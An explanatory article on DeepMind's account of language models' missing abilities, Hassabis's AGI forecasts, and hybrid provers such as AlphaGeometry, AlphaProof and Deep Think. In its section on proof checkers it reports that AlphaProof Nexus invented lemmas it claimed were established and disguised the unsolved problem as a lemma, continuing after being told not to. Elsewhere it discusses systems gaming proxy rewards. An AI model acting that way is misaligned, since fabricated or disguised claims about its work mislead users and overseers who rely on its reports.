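# Google DeepMind on what language models lack: reasoning, planning and world models

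## What Hassabis says is missing from language models

Demis Hassabis is an artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and led it as chief executive until August 2026. The lab became famous for AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first AI system to beat a world champion at the board game Go. It later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also builds Gemini, Google's family of large language models, which are the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote that the lab's founding mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as a system that can perform "almost any cognitive task at a human level". Hassabis has long held that language models will be a central part of such a system, but he has been much less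 sure that they will be enough on their own.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over Gemini and frontier research. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told staff that the move would free Hassabis to work on the larger questions about AGI. Nolan (2026) adds in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship Gemini model was months late and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic.

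### Prediction, planning and a wedding on an island

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this training in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, to give the missing word a higher probability. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights.

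Suppose someone in London asks such a model how to reach a wedding on a Scottish island by three o'clock on Saturday. After "Take the night train to", the model gives "Glasgow" a high probability and "marmalade" a tiny one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Output of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

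P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Nothing in the formula mentions ferries. Whatever the model has absorbed about ferries, it absorbed because that helped to predict text.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. For example, it might write that the ceremony is at three and the crossing takes two hours, so the noon ferry is the last safe one. The answer then also depends on those steps. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering what each would lead to, such as noticing that a cheaper, later train would miss the ferry. Search means generating many candidates, here itineraries, and comparing them by a score, perhaps the price plus a penalty for every tight connection. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Here it would predict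 how a gale would affect the crossing, or how long two people with a pram and a cake need to change platforms. These overlap in practice, since a chain of thought can contain a plan, and the quality of a plan depends on the predictions behind it.

### Jagged intelligence

The complaint about LLMs most associated with Hassabis is that their abilities are uneven, which he describes with a borrowed phrase, "jagged intelligence". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced it to a social media post of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy meant that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet fail at very dumb ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Within minutes Ethan Mollick pointed to a 2023 paper he had co-written on AI's "jagged technological frontier", and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen it. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged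 intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes Karpathy's further remark that it is "not always obvious which is which". This is the worst part for users, because a model that solves a hard problem may still fail at an easy one.

Hassabis made the same contrast in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's podcast. He said models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but still played chess poorly and made fairly trivial mistakes on logic problems phrased in a certain way.

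Hassabis attributed the errors to several causes. Some arise before the model starts reasoning, when its input is split into tokens. The model may not receive each letter separately, so it can miscount the letters in a word, and splitting an image into tokens can cause similar errors. Other errors arise because the model uses its thinking time poorly. Newer models spend longer on a chain of thought before they answer, but Hassabis doubted that they consistently used this time to check the draft, with or without tools, and he put progress there at perhaps halfway. He also pointed out that a model's probability for each next token does not measure its confidence in a whole statement. He thought engineers could fix each of these faults, "and then you can see what's left".

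Mitchell expects a good deal to be left. She argues that the unevenness comes from intrinsic limits of systems that learn to mimic language, and she cites an experiment by Apple researchers that tokenization cannot easily explain. The researchers added an irrelevant remark to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 whatever their size. All the models in a 2025 test did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals. Those models are now old and a current one may well pass, but that would not show whether the unevenness is a collection of separate bugs that can be fixed over time. If Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is right that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", each fix will leave other gaps. Hassabis's list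 of causes leans towards separate bugs, though his "what's left" leaves room for Sutskever's view.

Hassabis treats consistency as part of what "general" means. Because the human brain is the only known general intelligence, he thinks a system must match all its cognitive functions to count as general. He also sees a practical need for consistency. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he said in a Bloomberg interview on 20 January 2026 that being good at 95% of a task is no use to someone who wants to hand the task over and forget about it.

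The definition seems to have become stricter over time. The definition in the 2024 essay covered "almost any" cognitive task. In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis included every cognitive capability humans have, "and I mean all", up to the level of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, as well as the physical skill of elite athletes. Kantrowitz suggested that many people would call that superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done these things with ordinary human brains. That is true of each achievement separately, but no one person has managed them all, so his definition requires a system to match the best humans in every field at once.

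Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, has treated AGI as a matter of degree. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper he co-wrote, rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of general AI because they were competent at some tasks but weak at most. Uneven performance lowers a system's rating, whereas Hassabis would not call such a system AGI at all. The ratings also exclude physical tasks.

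### Tests for a general system

In July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis described how he would check. Testers would first use brute force, running the system through tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. Then several hundred leading specialists, each as eminent in their field as Terence Tao is in mathematics, would have a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If they found none, he would be fairly confident. Fridman objected that humans have obvious flaws too, and that experts would soon take the system's abilities for granted and focus on what it could not do. Fridman thought one or two astonishing results might be more persuasive.

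Hassabis proposed giving a system everything people had written up to 1900 and seeing whether it comes up with special and general relativity. He also suggested asking it to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go, which is much harder than finding a new move in Go. He would look for several such results in different fields, and would still check for weaknesses afterwards.

By February 2026, when he spoke at a summit in New Delhi, he had moved the cut-off to 1911 and asked only for general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* records his view that the systems of the day "clearly would not be capable" of it. The later date makes the test easier because the training text could include special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In both versions, far less text is available than a modern model normally learns from, so a failure might only show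 that the model had too little training data. A success would be hard to explain away, provided no later text, such as a modern editor's footnote, had got into the training data.

### The rest of the list

The relativity test is about posing questions, an ability Hassabis has repeatedly said is missing. In July 2025 he said that systems did well with very specific instructions but could not narrow a vague one, such as inventing a game as good as Go, to something tractable. At Davos in January 2026, in a session with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he called coming up with the question or the theory "much much harder" than solving an existing conjecture, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He still described it as the next hurdle in June 2026, in remarks that 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) reported in Chinese.

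The other items on his list vary. In December 2025 Hassabis named continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. He also wanted a model to recognise when it is uncertain and decline to answer. In January 2026 he kept continual learning and added better memory, long-term planning and more efficient context windows (the context window is the text a model can take into account at once). He wanted a system to keep only what is important, as he says the brain does. His example of long-term planning was a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. In New Delhi he listed only continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. In June he named memory again, along with consolidation and not forgetting, and by then he was saying that long contexts would not solve the problem.

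Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency and the ability to pose questions recur across Hassabis's lists. The omissions probably mean little, since these were short answers to different interviewers. Nothing suggests that he left out memory in February because somebody had solved it, and no solution was announced for the uncertainty problem, which he listed in December but not in January or February.

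DeepMind already builds two of the other things Hassabis says are missing. One is hybrid systems, which join a neural network to a separate component such as a search algorithm or a proof checker. He thinks work on adding the kind of search AlphaGo had to LLMs is still at an early stage. The other is world models, which he considers essential because long-term planning in the real world depends on predicting consequences, and text seldom records how things move or feel. He has conceded, though, that language models learned more about the world from text than he had expected.

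### How Hassabis differs from LeCun

Hassabis lists many things that LLMs lack, but he does not think they are the wrong approach. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, wrongly grouped him with people who do, reporting in Fortune magazine that he and Yann LeCun had declared LLMs "not a path to human-level intelligence". Kahn did add that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found a company devoted to world models, "went further" than Hassabis.

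Six months earlier he had told Fridman it was "kind of 50/50" whether anything new was needed or scaling existing methods would be enough. In the January interview with Kantrowitz, he thought AGI might take one or two more big breakthroughs, and said that if pushed he would side with those who think scaling alone won't be enough. But he was sure that large foundation models, the broad class that includes LLMs, would be a key component of the final system, and he rejected LeCun's view of them as "some kind of dead end". For him, the only debate was whether they are "a key component or the only component". Kahn applied the phrase "nowhere near" to AGI as a whole, but in Kantrowitz's text it comes straight after a passage about founding a new genre of art.

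LeCun, by contrast, said at Davos, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs." He wants a completely different approach, with systems that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions. Both men want world models for much the same reason, but LeCun would build on them instead of LLMs, while Hassabis plans to merge them with Gemini. If an LLM reached AGI by scale alone, that would prove LeCun wrong but would match one of the two possibilities Hassabis allows for.

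Hassabis may have moved slightly towards LeCun's position since July 2025. By December he was betting that AGI would need both scaling and innovation, and he leaned the same way in January. Yet in a Bloomberg interview that month he was again at 50/50 on whether transformers, the network design behind LLMs, would suffice alone, and he guessed that fewer than five breakthroughs remained. He also has a stake in whether new ideas are needed. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed, he predicted a growing advantage for labs that can invent new algorithms, a strength he has often claimed for his own lab.

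### The forecasts

Hassabis's list of what is missing stayed long even as his predicted dates for AGI moved closer. His latest prediction comes from an October 2026 Wall Street Journal profile. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reported it in India, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported it in China.

| Date | Forecast for AGI | Source |
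|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50% chance by 2030 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| January 2026 | still 50% by the end of the decade | World Economic Forum |
| January 2026 | five to ten years away | Kantrowitz |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | Kanchwala |

Hassabis's two January 2026 forecasts are hard to reconcile. Five to ten years from then means 2031 to 2036, which begins after the date by which he gave AGI an even chance. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about the earlier numbers. Still, Hassabis clearly came to expect AGI sooner during 2026. In August he told his staff that AGI felt "close at hand", and in October he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His October forecast points to about 2028 or 2029. He seems to have returned to roughly his estimate from January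 2025, when he called AGI "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030.

Hassabis gave that January 2025 forecast just after listing reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent hypotheses as missing. Critics find the forecast hard to believe alongside that list. Researchers have worked on several of these problems for decades, and Hassabis does not claim to know how many breakthroughs remain. If there were five unsolved problems, each with an independent 80% chance of being solved within three years, the chance of solving all five in that time would be only about 33%.

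The best reply is that the missing abilities may not be independent. A method that let a model learn continually would probably improve its memory too, and better memory would help with long plans, so one or two discoveries might supply most of what is missing. Hassabis's talk of "one or two" breakthroughs suggests that he sees it this way, and he thinks there is some chance that scaling alone will be enough. AI might also shorten the research. At Davos, Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help to produce the next generation of models, and Hassabis agreed that this could speed up progress if it worked.

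The reply makes a short forecast coherent, but it is weaker evidence that the forecast is right. 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs as one reason for the October figure, but a promising drug pipeline is no sign that anyone has solved continual learning. In January Hassabis himself thought it unproven that the loop could close without a human in it. He also explained that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science because a computer can verify the output, while a prediction in physics may have to wait for an experiment. By that reasoning, the loop should help least with asking good questions, the ability he rates highest, because there is no quick way to check whether a question was worth asking.

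## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: a language model joined to a proof checker

Hassabis has a general recipe for getting a system to go beyond what people already know. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he described his lab's best-known systems as combining a model, which captures existing knowledge of a problem, with a search, which looks for something new. A random search would take far too long, so the search also needs an objective, a score that rises as it gets closer to a solution.

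AlphaGo worked this way. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so no program can go through them all. One of AlphaGo's neural networks, which had learned from human games, gave each legal move a probability. Another estimated who was winning. A tree search then explored thousands of possible continuations, at each point picking the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

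Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move, and c is a constant. At first the search follows the moves the network rates most probable. Their bonus shrinks as n grows, so the search eventually tries the moves it has neglected. After 10,000 visits, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.01c, the same as a move with a probability of one half that the search has already tried 5,000 times.

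Those odds are similar to the odds of a move in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose its 37th move, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move. Hassabis credits the tree search with finding it, since a program that copied the most likely human move would have played elsewhere.

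He does not expect the recipe to work on every problem. The model can guide the search only if the problem has some pattern to learn, and he suspects that factoring large numbers may have none. He also doubts that a simple search on top of a model could produce a good conjecture. Proving a theorem suits the recipe better, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid.

### AlphaGeometry

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, described AlphaGeometry, a system that joins a language model to a symbolic engine. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts until it can deduce nothing more. It also does algebra with angles, lengths and ratios. For example, it deduces that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because b and d both equal half of a + c.

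The engine can only reason about points that are already in the diagram. Many olympiad proofs depend on adding a point or a line, and there are infinitely many to choose from. This is the language model's job. A simple case is a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

1. The engine starts from AB = AC, fails to reach the conclusion and runs out of deductions.
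2. The language model adds a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has two more facts: BD = DC, and D lies on the line BC.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal.
5. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles at B and C in the original triangle.

The Greek mathematician Pappus proved the same theorem without an extra point, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. Whether a proof needs a new point therefore depends partly on the engine's rules, so the language model has to learn what its engine cannot prove alone.

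Very few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so the researchers generated their own. Their program drew nearly a billion random diagrams, and the engine deduced everything it could about each one. For each deduced fact, the program traced back which parts of the diagram the proof had used. Sometimes these included points that the fact itself did not mention. In one example, the proof that the line HA is perpendicular to BC relied on two other points, D and E. The program removed D and E from the problem and made adding them the first step of the solution. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million involved an added point.

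They trained the language model only on these examples. It had 151 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, so it could write only about geometry. For the test, they used 30 problems from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Full-angle method | 2 |
| Gröbner bases (algebra on coordinates) | 4 |
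| Older rule-based engine | 7 |
| Older engine with human-written heuristics | 9 |
| Wu's method (algebra on coordinates), the previous best | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine with human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved more than half of the problems that AlphaGeometry solved, and the small language model added 11. GPT-4 added only one in the same role. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence about current general models, but it does show how much the special training helped. The amount of search mattered less. AlphaGeometry normally kept up to 512 alternative sets of added points under consideration, but it still solved 21 problems with only 8, so the model's first few guesses were usually good enough.

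*AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024) reports that the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the problems. The comparison is rough because contestants read the problems in ordinary language, whereas the researchers translated them into a specialised one that could express only 75% of the olympiads' geometry problems. Geometry also makes up only about a third of an olympiad. Ngô Bảo Châu, a Fields medallist, thought geometry made sense as a subject because, as in chess, there are few sensible moves at each step.

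AlphaGeometry 2 kept the original's design but used a Gemini-based language model, about ten times more synthetic data and an engine about a hundred times faster. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) also extended the language it uses to express problems to cover moving objects and more kinds of equation. They found that it outperformed the average gold medallist. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it could solve 83% of all olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, against 53% for the original. The 53% is much lower than the original's score of 25 out of 30 partly because this count includes problems that the original's language could not express.

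### AlphaProof

Most areas of mathematics have no engine that can deduce every reachable conclusion in a few minutes. DeepMind built AlphaProof for algebra and number theory. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and colleagues published the full method in Nature in November 2025.

A Lean proof is a series of steps called tactics, such as "use induction". After each tactic, Lean lists the goals that remain, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. Proving a theorem is therefore similar to playing a game in which the list of goals is the position, a tactic is a move, and an empty list is a win. AlphaProof's network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search like AlphaGo's uses these proposals and estimates to decide which sequences of tactics to explore.

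Unlike a move in Go, a single tactic can create several goals, all of which must be proved. Induction, for instance, requires a proof of the first case and a proof that each case leads to the next. The search therefore scores such a split by its hardest goal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system.

The network improved through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward rather than imitation. This needed a great many problems, but people have written relatively little in Lean. The team therefore trained a Gemini model to translate a million problems from English into Lean, as Hubert explained in a briefing covered by Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). The translator eventually produced about 80 million Lean statements, according to the Ars Technica article *DeepMind’s latest*,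 so each problem must have yielded many versions.

Many of the translations were imperfect but still useful. For example, if the translator left out the word "positive" and turned a true theorem into a false one, AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it, and Lean could check the disproof. Each checked proof or disproof became training data for the network, which could then solve harder problems.

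For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it had seen the question. It generated variations of the problem, which might include special cases or a slightly weaker claim, and tried to prove those. It updated its network's weights with each success and continued until it could prove the original. A student who gets stuck might also try easier versions first, but AlphaProof needed far more of them.

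### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind tried both systems on the six problems of the 2024 olympiad. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so the four solutions earned 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

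In other respects, the systems and the students competed on different terms. People translated the problems into formal language by hand for the systems. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took minutes for one problem and up to three days for others. However, AlphaProof had to work out the answers as well as prove them. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped to mark the solutions, was impressed that a program could find one of the non-obvious constructions it used.

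One of the unsolved problems was about a snail that must cross a large grid with hidden monsters. Three attempts are always enough, and the argument is short once someone sees the trick. The essay *alphaproof and the imo* suggested that the unsolved problems needed more creativity, and raised the possibility that such systems could only produce straightforward solutions. That explanation fits the snail problem but not the problem that only five contestants solved. Another possible reason is that combinatorics is awkward to express formally. Trinh and colleagues had already said that this work was at an early stage in combinatorics. Two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

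An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which works in ordinary language, has since surpassed that score, reaching gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025 (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*).

### Learning beyond human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton use AlphaProof as evidence in an argument about how AI should learn in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and advised on AlphaProof, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They think learning from human data is reaching its limits, because labs have used most of the good text and no text contains discoveries that nobody has made yet. To make such discoveries, they argue, a system must learn mainly from the results of its own actions. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated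 about 100 million of its own.

The main objection is that few activities have anything like Lean. A proof checker gives a clear verdict, usually within seconds, and persuasive wording can't change it. Tutors and doctors have no equivalent. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurable results, such as exam marks for a tutor and heart rate or sleep for a health assistant. But these are only proxies for what people want. A tutor trained hard enough on exam marks may learn to drill pupils on past papers without improving their understanding. Silver and Sutton would let users correct the measure when they dislike the results. That should help, but users would correct it only after the harm was done, and some results, such as whether a treatment prevents heart disease, take decades to appear.

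AlphaProof also depended on people, who wrote the million problems it practised on and built Lean's library of definitions and theorems. The example supports a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests: experience can take a system well beyond its human examples when people have already supplied good questions and a reliable way to check the answers.

### The provers of 2026

By 2026 DeepMind was using AlphaProof as a tool for a general language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of a system called AlphaProof Nexus. In the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a draft proof in Lean, receives any error messages and revises the draft. Lean lets the draft use "sorry" in place of a missing step, but the finished proof may not contain it.

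The full version can also send gaps to AlphaProof, and it runs an evolutionary search over the drafts. Lean can't rank unfinished drafts because it rejects them all, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks them by how plausible, clear and novel they look. The team ran this version on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

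The researchers then tried simpler systems on the nine solved problems. Neither AlphaProof on its own, using tree search, nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any. The basic version with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all nine, which surprised the researchers because such simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when the team planned the project. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the simpler systems on two of the problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others.

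The basic version only attempted problems that the full version had already solved, so nobody knows how many of the 353 it would have solved by itself. Even so, the result weakens the case that language models need an elaborate search algorithm on top, because much of the search had been reduced to writing a draft, reading the errors and trying again. Every successful version still needed Lean to check its proofs. The result also weakens Silver and Sutton's case, because AlphaProof, which had learned from millions of its own proofs, did worse than a model that had started from human text. That comparison is not entirely fair, since AlphaProof seems to have run without the days of extra training it had in 2024.

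*LEAP* (2026), from Google, also has general language models write Lean proofs with feedback from the checker. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, which applies the method to software. Its agents proved that the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal hold down to the level of machine instructions. Kohli and Chaudhuri report that the proof has over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million.

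In December 2026 DeepMind announced that its Gemini 4 agents had proved a case of a 1984 conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra about the average size of certain algebraic structures. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano released 261 pages of papers on this and a related result, but had not yet released the Lean code that people outside the company would need to check the proof.

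### What the checker guarantees

Long proofs show why a checker is valuable. AlphaGeometry's solution to one problem from the 2015 olympiad had 109 steps. If a language model alone wrote a proof that long, with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, the whole proof would be correct only about one time in three (0.99¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.33). A checker keeps wrong steps out of accepted proofs, so they only waste time.

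The language model remains as unreliable as before. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best drafts for a sample of problems that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to solve. Some relied on lemmas, or intermediate results, that the system had labelled as established in the mathematical literature, but the researchers checked and found that it had invented them. Other drafts moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, and the system kept doing this after the researchers told it not to. Lean rejected all these drafts because they contained "sorry", but in a subject without a checker, a reader might have believed them. The hybrid system therefore deals with the inconsistency that Hassabis complains about only by filtering out the model's errors.

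Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For two of the Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus first proved versions that used the wrong definition of density, and the researchers had to correct the statements and run it again. It also solved a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. With further help from the researchers, the system settled that version too. DeepMind's Formal Papers project, which has translated thousands of research papers into Lean, still needs people to review the results, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026).

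EconoTimes points out that the Signal proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library. Someone who hears that "Signal is verified" could easily assume the proof covers more.

AlphaProof Nexus did best in fields such as number theory and combinatorics, where Lean's library is well developed and problems often break into manageable parts. Outside mathematics, a program can usually check only part of a task. For the island wedding, it could confirm that a plan uses real trains and leaves enough time to change platforms, but it could not prove that the noon ferry will sail.

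## Gemini Deep Think: reasoning and planning in ordinary language

Gemini Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that uses extra computation on a hard problem before it answers. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an advanced version solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 the year before, Deep Think worked in ordinary language from the official problem descriptions and kept to the contest's limit of four and a half hours (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

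The olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, called them "astonishing in many respects". But the coordinators did not examine the model or how DeepMind ran it, so the claim that it kept to the time limit depends on DeepMind's own account.

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier without officially entering the competition. Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as DeepMind's, noted that both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. Neither model had tools or internet access.

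### What DeepMind disclosed

An ordinary chain of thought follows one line of reasoning, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers, which DeepMind calls parallel thinking. For example, one attempt might prove that a quantity can't exceed 12 while another finds a case where it equals 12, which together show that the maximum is 12.

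DeepMind also trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included some general tips on olympiad problems in its instructions. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a version without this help got the same score.

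Luong and Lockhart do not say how many solutions the system explored at once, how it chose between them or how much computation it used. They also do not say how proofs were scored during training, which is a bigger gap. Lean can reject a faulty formal proof automatically, but a person or a model has to check a proof written in prose. If another language model checks it, the training may reward proofs that only look convincing.

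### Has the search gone?

Deep Think beat the previous year's systems without Lean, a geometry engine or a translator, and it was much faster. A well-trained language model therefore seems to no longer need symbolic machinery, at least for olympiad problems.

But Deep Think may still be searching. It generates several candidate solutions and uses them to reach an answer. This is close to what Hassabis means by search, except that the candidates are prose instead of moves in Go. Reinforcement learning could have taught the model which approaches tend to work, much as it taught AlphaProof which tactics to try.

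The Decoder reports that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5% on the same olympiad, against Deep Think's 83%. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a later workflow in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 write, check and refine a proof. This workflow solved five of the six problems, far more than the same models solved without it. So repeated attempts and checking can apparently close most of the gap without DeepMind's special training.

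This favours the second reading, though "inside the model" may be the wrong description. Search needs a way to score candidates, and DeepMind has not said what does the scoring in Deep Think. It also has not said whether the parallel lines of thought belong to one run of the model or whether an outside program starts several runs and collects the results.

### Chess with the search outside and inside

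The difference is easier to see in chess, because DeepMind researchers have built both kinds of search and published the details. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions). The model has the same design as Gemini but started from random weights and was trained only on games.

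Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so it contains a small world model of the board. For chess, the researchers took the training values from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, c, which they converted with a formula equivalent to

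chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A player who is one pawn ahead (c = 100) therefore gets about 59%.

In the external version, a separate program runs a tree search like AlphaGo's and calls the model whenever it reaches a new position. The program doesn't need to know the rules of chess, because the model lists the legal moves and tracks the board. If the model's reply breaks the required format, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity and never returns to it. The program wouldn't catch a wrong reply in the right format, but such errors were rare. The model's chosen move was legal in 99.9% of ordinary puzzle positions and in 99.6% of random positions that would never occur in a real game.

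| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating (Elo) |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling of the number of simulations added about 50 rating points on average. The full gain of 286 points corresponds to scoring about 84% against the version without search. The ratings are approximate and use a scale for chess programs, so they are not directly comparable with human ratings. The search used few simulations compared with other chess programs. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, used about 10,000 per move, and traditional engines use up to millions.

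For the internal version, the researchers trained the model further on search trees written as text. In a single reply, the model lists candidate moves, writes the position after each one, considers the opponent's answers and works back to the start, assuming both sides choose their best moves. In one example, its first choice was a move to d6, but searching one step further showed that a capture on g6 was the only winning move. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it could use more tokens.

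A language model can therefore learn to search by itself. It isn't clear whether this works as well as using an outside program, because the tests of internal search looked at most two moves deep and four moves wide. The researchers also stopped those games once one side was decisively ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

Both versions depended on a strong chess engine to label the training data, and neither could hold a conversation. No comparable engine exists for general conversation, and Schultz and colleagues say that how to design a good value function for it is an open question.

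Theory also helps explain why writing out intermediate steps works. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Denny Zhou and co-authors proved that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it must answer immediately. They also proved that with T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a trained model may get some of the T steps wrong.

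### Planning with an automatic evaluator

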